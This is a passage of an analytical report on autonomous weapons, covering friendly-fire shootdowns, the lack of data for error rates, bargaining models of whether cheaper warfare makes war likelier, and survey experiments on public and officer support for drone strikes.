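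The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They had labelled the two jets "unknown", then mistook them for Houthi anti-ship missiles. The ship's friend-or-foe equipment had been failing for weeks, and so had Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch did not know the friend-or-foe system was not working. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems, and the Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the cruiser had spent only seven days with the carrier's group, although it was in charge of the group's air defence.

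Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. The navy removed him from command in January 2025. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, but does not mention the failing equipment. Officers told reporters, including TWZ's, that the friend-or-foe problem came from software and affected ships across the fleet, and that the navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis.

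The Gettysburg's defect is a real example of the shared flaw that worries Scharre, since more than 30 American surface warships had fought in these operations. Only one is known to have shot down a friendly jet. The defect was dangerous on the Gettysburg partly because the data link was also unreliable and the crew had lost track of which aircraft were still in the air.

### Mistakes by human pilots in the 2026 Iran war

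On 1 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean ground-based missiles. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published four days later, reported that most observers suspected Patriot missiles. But The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 fired three missiles at the jets. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a port.

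Neither government appears to have published final findings, and in December the Associated Press was still attributing the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. If the report about the pilot is right, one person made the same mistake three times in quick succession. People can therefore repeat an error too, although the number of missiles a pilot carries limits how often he can do so.

The second, more recent case is an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The pilot ejected and was in good condition after his rescue. Central Command's preliminary finding is that the cause was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Toropin 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), and a full investigation is under way. The leading theory is that American forces hit the jet while trying to intercept an Iranian missile, according to *Pentagon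 ujawnił przyczyny katastrofy F-16*, a Polish report from RMF24 that relays the New York Times. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly (Slayton 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). No official has suggested that an autonomous weapon was involved, but it is too early to call this a purely human error, because investigators have not yet explained what the other aircraft's sensors showed its crew.

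The Pentagon announced at the same time that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" for attacks by friendly units on American or allied forces. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that there is "nothing 'friendly'" about such incidents. The new term covers both a pilot's misjudgment and a launch by a battery in automatic mode, so it will not help distinguish between them. It also excludes attacks on civilians, such as the Vincennes shootdown.

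Humans had made the same type of error earlier. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control of such weapons, cites that shootdown when arguing that people under time pressure overlook relevant information, and that machines could in theory decide faster and more accurately. The Patriot's record gives reason to doubt this argument, since its crews lacked good information partly because the machine had given them a wrong classification.

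The human and automated cases happened in similar settings. The Kuwaiti pilot and the crews of the Gettysburg and the Vincennes all acted during or soon after fighting, while they were expecting an attack. Taking automation away would not remove that pressure. CNA (2018), a study of recent battlefield experience by the Center for Naval Analyses, reached the related conclusion that keeping a human in charge of the trigger pull would not be enough to protect civilians.

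### AI-guided weapons in Libya, Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan

The best-known claim about a weapon that hunted people by itself comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that drones and autonomous weapons had hunted down and attacked Khalifa Haftar's troops the previous year as they retreated from forces allied with the government in Tripoli. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target, as one such weapon, and said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

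Many news reports presented this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed or show that the weapon chose its own targets in any particular attack. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to make the decision to attack. Even if the weapons did operate on their own, the panel did not report that they hit anyone other than Haftar's troops, whom their users intended to attack. The Libyan case is therefore uncertain evidence that someone has used an autonomous weapon against people, and it provides no evidence about mistakes.

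In Gaza the main controversy is over software that recommends targets. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli officers had used a program called Lavender to list suspected militants, although they knew that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong. Israel's military disputed the account. If the report is accurate, these errors may have killed many people, but Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since officers approved the strikes and aircrews carried them out. It is closer to the Patriot computer, whose recommendations operators approved, than to a drone that picks its own target.

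Both sides in Ukraine have used drones with software that steers them to a target during the last part of the flight. Sudan's civil war has also involved many drone attacks. There appears to be no published inquiry from either war that traces a mistaken attack to such software. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the drone destroys itself, its video link may already have failed, and the wreckage often lies on ground that the enemy holds. Nobody is obliged to investigate a destroyed lorry as an air force investigates a lost jet.

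### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

An error rate is the number of mistaken attacks divided by the number of occasions on which the weapon could have made one. Neither number is available for any autonomous weapon in service.

The Patriot in 2003 comes closest, because the war was short and several inquiries examined the shootdowns, but even its count of engagements came late. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported in 2003 that Central Command had not said how many Patriot missiles its forces had fired. If we treat the 11 engagements that Hawley counts, two of them against friendly aircraft, as independent trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 2% to 52%. The uncertainty is even greater because the engagements were not independent: all the crews had the same software and training. Dividing the same two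 shootdowns by the number of friendly flights, as in the previous section, gives a very different figure.

According to Military Times, a chart in the navy's investigation counts more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack American naval forces in the Red Sea since October 2023. Comparing the two missiles fired by the Gettysburg with that figure would not give an error rate, because the chart counts Houthi attempts rather than American engagements, and the number of friendly aircraft that ships tracked correctly in those months is not public.

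The second obstacle is secrecy about how armed forces use their weapons. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, catalogues 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. According to the study, many technical capabilities are not public, and the rules for when crews may fire are opaque and change with the situation. A system with an automatic mode may spend years in manual mode. The catalogue cites estimates that manufacturers have sold 850 Phalanx guns, which defend ships and bases at short range. We cannot calculate an accident rate from the small number of known accidents without knowing how many hours those guns spent in automatic mode and what flew past them during that time.

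Failures are also under-reported. The same study notes that defence ministries and manufacturers are unlikely to publish failed tests. Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred when the army tested new Patriot software, but outsiders have no count of them. Near misses in war are just as hard to trace. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that the coalition logged at least 60 false alarms of missile attack in the 1991 Gulf War, and that Patriots also fired at targets that did not exist. Most histories would not mention these events because no aircraft was shot down. The public knows about the Gettysburg's second missile because the crew it was fired at landed and spoke to investigators.

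The largest gap in the record is harm to civilians, because an air force knows how many jets it has lost but may never learn whom it hit on the ground. Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools* (2026) describes a British government review which found that adequate systems for tracking and investigating civilian harm did not exist, had fallen into disuse or did not suit modern war. An armed force that cannot count the civilians it kills also cannot say how many of them died because a machine chose the wrong target.

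Public databases do not supply the missing information. The AI Incident Database's *Patriot Missile System Misclassified US Navy Aircraft* wrongly says that the navy, rather than the army, operated the Patriot that killed Lieutenant White. It also records that an operator fired, which remains in dispute. A researcher who coded causes from such entries would count this as a human decision without knowing that Hawley disagrees.

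### Frequency, scale and the machine's share of the blame

The table shows the cases with the most detailed public accounts, along with the two from the Iran war for comparison. The last two rows are provisional.

| Case | What the machine did | What people did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Measured the airliner correctly but gave its track number to another aircraft | Misread its speed and height; the captain ordered the launch | 290 |
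| Tornado, 2003 | Classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile | Launched after about a minute | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Reported a missile that did not exist | Ordered launchers to ready; accounts differ on who fired | 1 |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Fired after a mechanical failure, according to officials | Made no decision to attack | 9 |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Friend-or-foe system and data link failed | Labelled jets "unknown"; the captain decided to fire | 0 |
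| F-15Es, 2026 | No fault reported | A Kuwaiti pilot reportedly fired three missiles | 0 |
| F-16, 2026 | No fault reported | Another American aircraft caused the loss | 0 |

Known mistaken attacks by air defence systems are rare, considering how many countries operate these systems and for how long. They happen mainly when crews expect an attack while friendly or civilian aircraft are flying nearby. This pattern is more reliable than any estimate of how often such attacks happen, because it holds for cases 36 years apart in different armed services. However, it applies to defensive systems supervised by people. The record contains almost nothing about weapons that search for targets over land without supervision, so it cannot show whether they would be safer or more dangerous.

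The number of deaths has depended mostly on whether an airliner was hit. *Meaning-less Human Control* lists two later airliners shot down by air defence missiles, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. Together they killed 474 people. Including the airliner shot down by the Vincennes, the total is 764 deaths, compared with 12 in the Patriot and Lohatla cases combined. In all three airliner cases, people appear to have made the decision to fire. No public case involves a whole fleet of autonomous weapons repeating one error, which is the catastrophe that Scharre fears most. But no country is known to have used such a fleet without supervision, so the lack of such a case is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

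It makes little sense to assign the machine a percentage of the blame. The Tornado would not have been shot down if any one of several failures had been avoided, so any division of blame depends on which failure an investigator regards as abnormal. A commander who expects transponders to fail will blame the software, and an engineer who expects operators to check the software will blame the crew. The division also depends on who is investigating, and the armed forces that wrote most of these reports were judging their own people, equipment and allies.

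In the two Patriot shootdowns, the machine supplied the false identification. On the Gettysburg, system faults removed information that could have corrected a human mistake. The computer on the Vincennes contributed less, though it made a fatal misunderstanding easier. People were present in every case but did not prevent the attack. The F/A-18 hit by a Patriot is the only one of these aircraft that a machine may have attacked without anyone deciding to fire, and it was lost while a safeguard against that was in force.

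## Why might weapons that work as designed make war more likely?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start even if they worked without fault. Leaders suffer politically at home when their soldiers die, so a leader who expects few deaths has less reason to avoid ordering an attack. Autonomous weapons can take over soldiers' most dangerous jobs, and better weapons can replace more soldiers, so the effect would grow as the technology improves.

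Some researchers think autonomous weapons will make it easier for strong states to invade much weaker ones. Between rivals of similar strength, they expect more small clashes, any of which might grow into a larger war. Each of these wars might kill fewer people than wars do now, but total deaths could still rise. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in an average war by a third, a 50% increase in the number of wars would cancel that reduction.

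This explains why a government might be more willing to attack, but not why its opponent would fight back instead of giving in. A weak state that knows its neighbour can invade cheaply has a strong reason to offer concessions before it is attacked. We need a model of both sides to see when cheaper war leads to more war and when it leads only to more concessions.

### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war destroys lives and resources and most wars end in some settlement. Both sides would have been better off agreeing to that settlement beforehand, so an explanation of war has to identify what stopped them.

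Suppose states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory, and the whole of it is worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*. Fighting causes losses worth *a* to A and *b* to B. On average, war is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers a peaceful settlement that gives it a share *x* if *x* is more than *p* − *a*, and B prefers that settlement to war if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. The settlements between those two limits form the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever fighting causes any losses.

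Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

Now suppose A acquires autonomous weapons and its cost of war falls from $20 to $5. War is then worth $45 to A, and the range runs from $45 to $70 instead of $30 to $70. The narrower range still contains many settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, so lower costs do not cause war by themselves.

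The weapons can still hurt B even if there is no war. If A held $35 before it bought them, it had no reason to fight, because war was worth only $30. Afterwards it would rather fight than keep $35, and if B knows this, B will hand over at least another $10, a loss that would not appear in a count of wars.

Two features of the model affect how it applies to autonomous weapons. First, Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so *a* = 0.2 means that war would cost A a fifth of the value of everything in dispute. Saving a thousand soldiers' lives therefore lowers *a* far more in a quarrel over a minor border post than in a war for national survival. Second, he treats each state as a single decision-maker and deliberately leaves out wars that leaders choose because other people bear the costs, although he thinks such wars are important. Simmons-Edler and colleagues have something like this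 in mind. Autonomous weapons might reduce the political cost to a prime minister far more than the cost to the country, and the decision depends on *a* as the prime minister counts it.

### When the attacker does not know the defender's costs

Fearon's first explanation of war is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has reasons to lie about them. For example, state B knows how much suffering it would accept before giving in, but state A can only guess. In the simplest version of the bargaining game, A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

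Fearon proves his result for many possible patterns of uncertainty. The arithmetic is easiest if B's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum *β*. Suppose A demands *p* + *d*, where *d* is the amount by which it pushes its luck. B fights if its cost of war is below *d*, which happens with probability *d*/*β*. If B accepts, A gets *p* + *d*, and if B fights, A can expect only *p* − *a*. A's average payoff is therefore

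*p* + *d* − (*d*/*β*)(*a* + *d*).

A larger *d* brings A more if B gives in but makes war more likely. If *a* is smaller than *β*, A's payoff is highest at *d* = (*β* − *a*)/2, and the chance of war is then (*β* − *a*)/(2*β*). Otherwise, A does best to demand only *p*, which B always accepts.

Suppose *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.4. A then demands 0.6. B accepts with a probability of 75%. Otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.3 to A. A's average payoff is 0.525, slightly more than the 0.5 it could have had for certain. A therefore prefers to run a 25% risk of war, even though fighting is worth less to it than the certain 0.5.

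| What changes | A's cost *a* | B's maximum cost *β* | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Only A's cost falls | 0.05 | 0.40 | 44% |
| Both fall by three-quarters | 0.05 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Only B's maximum cost falls | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0% |

When autonomous weapons reduce only the attacker's cost, the chance of war rises from 25% to about 44%, because A now loses less if B refuses its demand and so demands more. If both sides' costs fall in the same proportion, the chance of war stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio of *a* to *β*. In the last row, A has little reason to demand more than *p*, since it could gain at most 0.10 by doing so, while a war would cost it 0.20.

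The formula supports the claim that the effect grows as the weapons improve, but only up to a point, because the chance of war in this game would be 50% even if war cost A nothing. The formula also does not contain *p*, so a weapon that improves A's odds of victory without making war less costly does not change the risk of war, as long as A is not already demanding everything. A demands more, and B gives up more because its own prospects in a war are worse.

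These percentages depend on the uniform distribution and on A making only one offer, and nobody has measured *a* or *β* for a real dispute, so they are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more robust, since Fearon shows that some risk of war always remains once A's costs are low enough.

B cannot prevent the war just by telling A what its costs are. Every B, whether determined or not, wants A to think it is determined, because A then asks for less, so A learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon's example is July 1914, when Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government has to do something a bluffing government would not, such as mobilising its army, and such steps can themselves cause a war.

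### Threats against weaker states

Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, apply this reasoning to governments that use threats to get their way. They treat remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons together. As evidence that attackers can face very little danger, they cite 568 American strikes with remotely piloted drones between 2002 and 2015, in which no pilot was killed or injured.

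A government can show that it is serious by stationing a small force where any attack would kill its soldiers and so draw the whole country into the war. Strategists call this a tripwire. Sterbenz and Trager argue that a strong state with autonomous weapons has less need for one when it threatens a much weaker state. The weaker state believes the threat because it can see that its opponent would lose little by carrying it out.

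Weapons that lower the cost of fighting also make more disputes worth pursuing. In Sterbenz and Trager's account, a state is willing to fight when its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of what it would win, exceeds the cost. A state with an 80% chance of winning something it values at 10 would fight at a cost of 5 but not at a cost of 12. They therefore expect strong states to make more threats over minor issues they would previously have ignored. This adds to the effect in the table, which covers the risk within a single dispute. A state that presses eight disputes, each with a 25% chance of war, can expect two wars. If lower costs led it to press twelve, each with a 44% chance of war, it could expect about five.

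The weaker state's fear does not always prevent war. Governments often make their diplomatic messages believable by taking a risk, for example that the other side will arm itself or find allies. A very strong state risks little by making demands of a weak one, so its demands are weaker evidence of how much it cares. Sterbenz and Trager think such states will rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats. But reputation gives both sides a reason not to back down. If a strong state misjudges its target and meets unexpected resistance, it may fight because renegotiating would make it look weak. The target may resist because other neighbours are watching.

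They expect much less to change between states that can do each other serious damage. Autonomous weapons may make it easier to send forces abroad, but they do not stop an enemy's missiles from reaching a country's own cities. Sending a few drones to the border would do little to convince a nuclear-armed rival that a government was willing to risk nuclear war. Stationing soldiers as a tripwire might become a more convincing signal, since governments that can fight with machines will seldom put soldiers at risk.

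### How opponents respond

The weaker side has options besides surrender. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019), a study mainly of remotely piloted vehicles, argues that machines will make wars more frequent but less decisive.

Gartzke argues that wars often end when both sides have learned who would win and how much each is willing to suffer. A battle between machines shows which side has better machines, but it shows little about whether either government would accept the deaths of its people. Instead of conceding, the loser can build more robots and try again. He notes that the bombing campaign against Iraq in 1991 did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait.

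When a state fights with machines, Gartzke expects weaker opponents that cannot hurt its soldiers to attack its leaders, supply lines, allies and eventually its civilians instead. He suggests that a government that chose to fight because it expected few losses may give up after modest ones. In his example, the deaths of 18 American soldiers in Somalia persuaded President Clinton to withdraw from Mogadishu. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect more terrorism and assassination from states and groups that lack autonomous weapons, as a way to deter or punish those that have them.

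This is compatible with Sterbenz and Trager's view that cheap weapons make threats more credible, because the two claims concern different beliefs. The target of a threat has to judge both whether the attacker will attack and whether it will keep fighting once it starts to suffer. Autonomous weapons make the attack more believable, but they may make the target doubt that the attacker will persist. A target that expects to be attacked but thinks its enemy will eventually give up has a reason to fight a long war instead of conceding.

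Retaliation also affects the cost *a* in Fearon's model. If leaders foresee that their enemy will respond by bombing trains at home, they should count those deaths before they attack, and *a* will fall by less than the saving in soldiers suggests. The outcome is worse if they do not foresee it. Suppose a government believes that its cost has fallen from 0.20 to 0.05 when it is still 0.20. In the worked example, it would run a 44% risk of a war that cost it as much as before.

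Gartzke is not certain that automation will lead to more wars. He predicts that conflict will become more frequent if machines lower the cost of fighting, but elsewhere in the same article he writes that automation should mainly "relocate contests". He expects opponents to settle where everyone knows that the side with the machines will win, and states to begin using force where it used to be too expensive. If he is right, the number of wars could stay the same while their locations and victims changed.

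### First strikes, shifting power and wider ownership

In the examples so far, both sides can rely on a settlement. Fearon's other main explanation of war is that sometimes they can't, because one side would gain by breaking it.

Autonomous weapons can make war more likely by reducing its costs when attacking first is an advantage. Suppose that each side has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40% chance if the other does. A will accept peace only if its share of what is in dispute is at least 0.6 − *a*, and B only if A's share is at most 0.4 + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the two sides' costs of war. If war costs each side 0.20, A's share can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. If autonomous weapons reduce both costs to 0.05, A needs at least 0.55 and B will allow at most 0.45, so no stable settlement exists. Both would still prefer an even split to a war, but neither can trust the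 other not to attack first.

An equal cut in both sides' costs left the risk of war unchanged in the table, but here it removes every stable settlement. Weapons that work perfectly can therefore be dangerous even when both sides have equal numbers of them, if striking first brings a large advantage. Sterbenz and Trager think it might, because autonomous weapons react faster than people and could disable an enemy's forces before the enemy responds.

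Fearon himself doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the benefit of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks such advantages more plausibly narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war and make other problems harder to solve. He also points out that military technology favouring attackers can discourage war. If a new weapon makes total victory and total defeat more likely and a stalemate less likely, a cautious government may decide that fighting has become too dangerous.

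A second cause of broken promises is a change in the balance of power. Suppose A has a 50% chance of winning a war this year, but its new autonomous fleet will permanently raise this to 56% next year. Once A is stronger it will demand more, and no court can hold it to a promise not to. If B values each year's benefits at nine-tenths of the previous year's, Fearon's condition implies that B should attack now if war would cost it less than 4% of the total value of what is in dispute, counting all future years. This holds even if A offers B everything this year. If A's chance of winning were going to rise to 60%, B should attack if war would cost it less than 40% of that total.

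Powell (2006) argues more generally that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of commitment problem, including first-strike advantages. An autonomous weapons programme could cause such a shift if it gave one state a big lead within a few years. A state that fell behind would have a reason to fight before the programme was complete, and a stronger reason if it had cheap weapons of its own.

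How long a lead would last depends on how easily the technology spreads. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect it to spread widely, since the software comes from civilian research and the onboard computers need not be powerful. They cite the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, whose onboard computer performs 100 trillion operations per second. The American limit on chip exports in 2023 was 4,800 trillion. They therefore think restrictions on chips or researchers cannot keep autonomous weapons in a few hands.

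If more governments owned autonomous weapons, more of them could attack cheaply, which would put more pairs of neighbours at risk of war. But any one state's advantage would also shrink sooner, which weakens both its temptation to exploit that advantage and its rival's reason to strike before the advantage grows. Weapons spread unevenly, so the dangerous period is probably the years when one side of a dispute has them and the other does not.

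### A contest over a third country

Many people worry less about two great powers attacking each other than about one attacking a smaller country that the other might defend. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from the graduate school of RAND, an American research organisation, models this situation as a game. It was submitted in August 2023, and RAND published it in July 2026.

Autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the attacker's chances of success, reducing the economic costs of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting, according to one dissertation. None of these effects is certain, and each would give America's competitors only a slightly greater incentive to use force. In the dissertation's survey of Russians, robotic weapons did not significantly change support for an intervention.

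The lower economic costs correspond to a fall in *a*. Better prospects of success are harder to fit into the one-demand game, because a higher *p* led to larger concessions there but no additional risk of war. But that result assumed that A and B agree about *p*. If each player in Fearon's $100 example is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 can give both that much.

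New weapons may well produce such disagreements. Fearon describes how Japan in 1904 knew much more than Russia about the quality of Japan's reformed army and about Russian weaknesses. Japan could not convince the Russians without revealing how it planned to win, and Russia refused to compromise with an opponent it considered weak. Much of the value of an autonomous weapon lies in its software, which an enemy cannot assess from satellite photographs or parades. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments could also overestimate their own secret weapons when few outsiders have assessed them.

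The dissertation advises the United States to invest in technology that improves its chances of winning and makes it cheaper to mobilise, more than in technology that makes fighting itself cheaper. This would make its promise to defend the third country more believable and so deter an attack. The advice partly conflicts with Sterbenz and Trager's view that cheap mobilisation is weak evidence of determination. Both could be right, because an ally that can arrive quickly and cheaply is more likely to come, even if its arrival shows little about how long it would stay.

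### Would defenders gain as much as attackers?

The theory predicts more war mainly when autonomous weapons help the attacker more than the defender. If a threatened country buys them too, its own soldiers are also safer, so *β* falls along with *a* and the risk in the one-demand game returns to 25%. If only the defender's costs fall, the risk disappears. On this model, an arms-control policy that stopped weak states from acquiring these weapons while strong states kept them would increase the risk of war.

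But autonomous weapons are unlikely to reduce the defender's losses as much as the attacker's. An invader fights on someone else's land and can lose mostly machines, while the defender's civilians can still die or lose their homes, however few soldiers it uses. *β* includes those losses, so even a defender with the same weapons may have much more to lose. The objection is stronger for disputes over uninhabited islands or airspace than for invasions.

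Cheap weapons could also make defence more effective. In the earlier example, striking first raised each side's chance of winning to 60%. If striking first instead lowers it to 40%, and both costs are 0.05, the range runs from 0.35 to 0.65, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 if it makes no difference who attacks. A large defensive advantage can more than make up for a fall in the costs of war. An automated gun that shoots down missiles over a port helps the defender, as does a minefield, but a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and hunts for vehicles can help either side. Whether the risk of war rises therefore depends heavily on which kinds of autonomous weapon governments buy, and not just on how many.

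RAND analysts Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak raise a broader objection in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They examined six ways AI might lead to war. These include lower costs of aggression, shifts in the balance of power and preventive war, according to RAND's summary from November 2025. They concluded that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the danger.

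These reasons are strongest for wars between great powers, where Sterbenz and Trager also expect little change. Human oversight protects better against accidents than against structural risk, because the officials in charge of it may want the war. And a conclusion about whether AI will directly cause a major war doesn't rule out that it could contribute to small ones.

None of these claims has had a rigorous test. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises arguments about the destabilising effects of military AI for relying on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames. The bargaining model does not test the claims either, but it shows that researchers would have to measure how much the weapons reduce the costs of war that leaders on each side care about. The case for concern is strongest where a powerful state has a dispute with a neighbour that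 has no nuclear weapons, no committed ally and no autonomous weapons of its own.

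## Are leaders and publics readier to use force when no soldiers are at risk?

In the bargaining model, war becomes more likely when a new weapon reduces the losses that an attacking government's leaders care about. People looking for evidence of this often confuse three questions: whether the public approves more readily of attacks that put no soldiers at risk, whether leaders order such attacks more often, and whether more wars begin. The answers can differ. Voters might prefer drones to bombers without wanting more attacks, and a president might order hundreds of small strikes without starting a war that he would otherwise have avoided. Nearly all the evidence concerns remotely piloted drones.

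### Public approval

In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) gave a representative sample of 1,000 American adults a mock news story about a planned US attack on al Qaeda training camps in Yemen. They randomly varied whether the story said the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Readers rated their support for the attack on a seven-point scale. The researchers ran the same experiment with 1,202 people from an online labour market. The two surveys were about a month apart.

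Many people supported the attack whatever the weapon. In the representative sample, the odds of giving it the highest rating were 28% lower among those who read about paratroopers than among those who read about drones. If 40% of the drone group had chosen the highest rating, for example, about 32% of the paratrooper group would have done so. In the online sample, the odds were 35% to 37% lower. Support was about the same for crewed aircraft as for drones in both samples, probably because enemies have shot down so few American pilots in recent decades that people regard all air attacks as fairly safe. Participants expected more American casualties with paratroopers, but roughly the same chance of success and the same civilian harm with all three options, which suggests that concern for soldiers explains the difference. *Prone to Drone*, a dissertation based on a series of experiments, also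 reports more support for force when drones replace ground troops.

Ordinary polls are less useful here. In a May 2015 Pew Research Center poll, 58% of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. But CNAS (2016), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that such questions may only measure support for air strikes in general. Schulman (2018), in *Weird Birds*, relays the political scientist Sarah Kreps's finding that American support for drone strikes is high but falls sharply when people learn of civilian casualties. In an online experiment that Lawfare describes, civilian deaths appeared to reduce support more than about 25 American casualties did.

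Drones gained more support relative to crewed aircraft when the question involved another state. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* surveyed 259 Americans, 263 Indians and 656 people interested in security policy, nearly half of whom had some military service, about sending aircraft into disputed territory. Half of each group read about drones and half about crewed aircraft, and in both versions the aircraft had a 50% chance of being shot down. All three groups were significantly more willing to send drones.

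The size of this effect is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. CNAS reports that American public support was almost 52% for drones and ten points lower for crewed aircraft. A ten-point gap would not normally be statistically significant with about 130 people reading each version, but CNAS says this gap was significant and the largest of the three. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports a much larger gap, apparently for the expert group, with almost 70% support for drones and 38% for crewed aircraft.

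Even a large gap in support between uncrewed and crewed attacks would not show that people want more force overall. Schulman summarises another survey, by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, in which Americans preferred uncrewed attacks but did not clearly become more willing to attack. They preferred crewed aircraft when the risk to civilians was high.

### Do people stop looking for alternatives?

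Sarah Kreps and the philosopher John Kaag argue that drones create a moral hazard, an insurance term for the temptation to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with 1,147 people recruited online. Participants read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge from militants, using drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half read that other measures, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis, would probably work, and half read that these measures would probably fail.

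People were roughly 10% to 20% less likely to support the attack when there were good alternatives. The drop was similar for each type of force, including drones, which suggests that drones did not make people careless about force. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that the danger of moral hazard among the American public is overstated.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The experiment gives good reason to reject the idea that drones make people indifferent to peaceful options, but it was too small to rule out that drones modestly reduce interest in those options. It also concerned joining a war already under way in Iraq. And a leader could find it easier to attack even if the public weighed the alternatives the same way for every weapon, because support would start higher with drones than with ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke accept something like this elsewhere in the book. Comparing missions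 with different aims, they found that drones seem to make all kinds of combat politically easier, which could at the margin let leaders fight more wars. The extra support appeared to be smallest for counterterrorism, where Americans were already willing to risk soldiers, so the Yemen experiment may understate how much drones raise support for wars that matter less to them.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. In the dissertation that RAND published in 2026, robotic weapons did not significantly change Russians' support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. This is evidence against the claim that such weapons reliably make wars popular, but it does not rule out a small effect. Walsh and Schulzke's gap between drones and paratroopers was only marginally significant among 1,000 Americans before they adjusted for age, party and other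 characteristics, and a survey of similar size could easily miss a gap like that. Public opinion may also matter less to the Kremlin than to an American president who faces re-election.

Together, the experiments give fairly good evidence that Americans are somewhat readier to approve an attack by drones than one by ground troops. The evidence that they favor drones over crewed aircraft is less consistent, and the evidence that people want more attacks overall is weaker still.

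### Officers and officials

Leaders often decide on attacks with advice from people who know far more about weapons than the public does. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked 78 American military staff and students at two air force colleges to imagine that they were planners at a regional command. In the scenario, the United States planned to destroy a factory where a hostile state was developing chemical weapons. Each participant read a randomly assigned plan that used special operations troops, crewed bombers or remotely piloted aircraft. Every plan had the same 50% chance that the enemy would attack the American force and the same moderate likelihood of success. Lin-Greenberg also gave the scenario to 303 members of the public.

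| Force in the plan | Officers who would launch | Public who would launch |
|---|---|---|
| Special operations troops | 8% (2 of 25) | 61% (62 of 102) |
| Crewed bombers | 31% (8 of 26) | 52% (50 of 96) |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | 63% (17 of 27) | 57% (60 of 105) |

Each officer considered only one plan and could refuse it, so the results reflect willingness to attack as well as any preference between weapons. Of 100 such officers, about 31 would recommend the attack if they had only bombers, and about 63 would if they had drones. Roughly half of the drone attacks would therefore replace bomber attacks the officers would have recommended anyway, and the other half would be additional.

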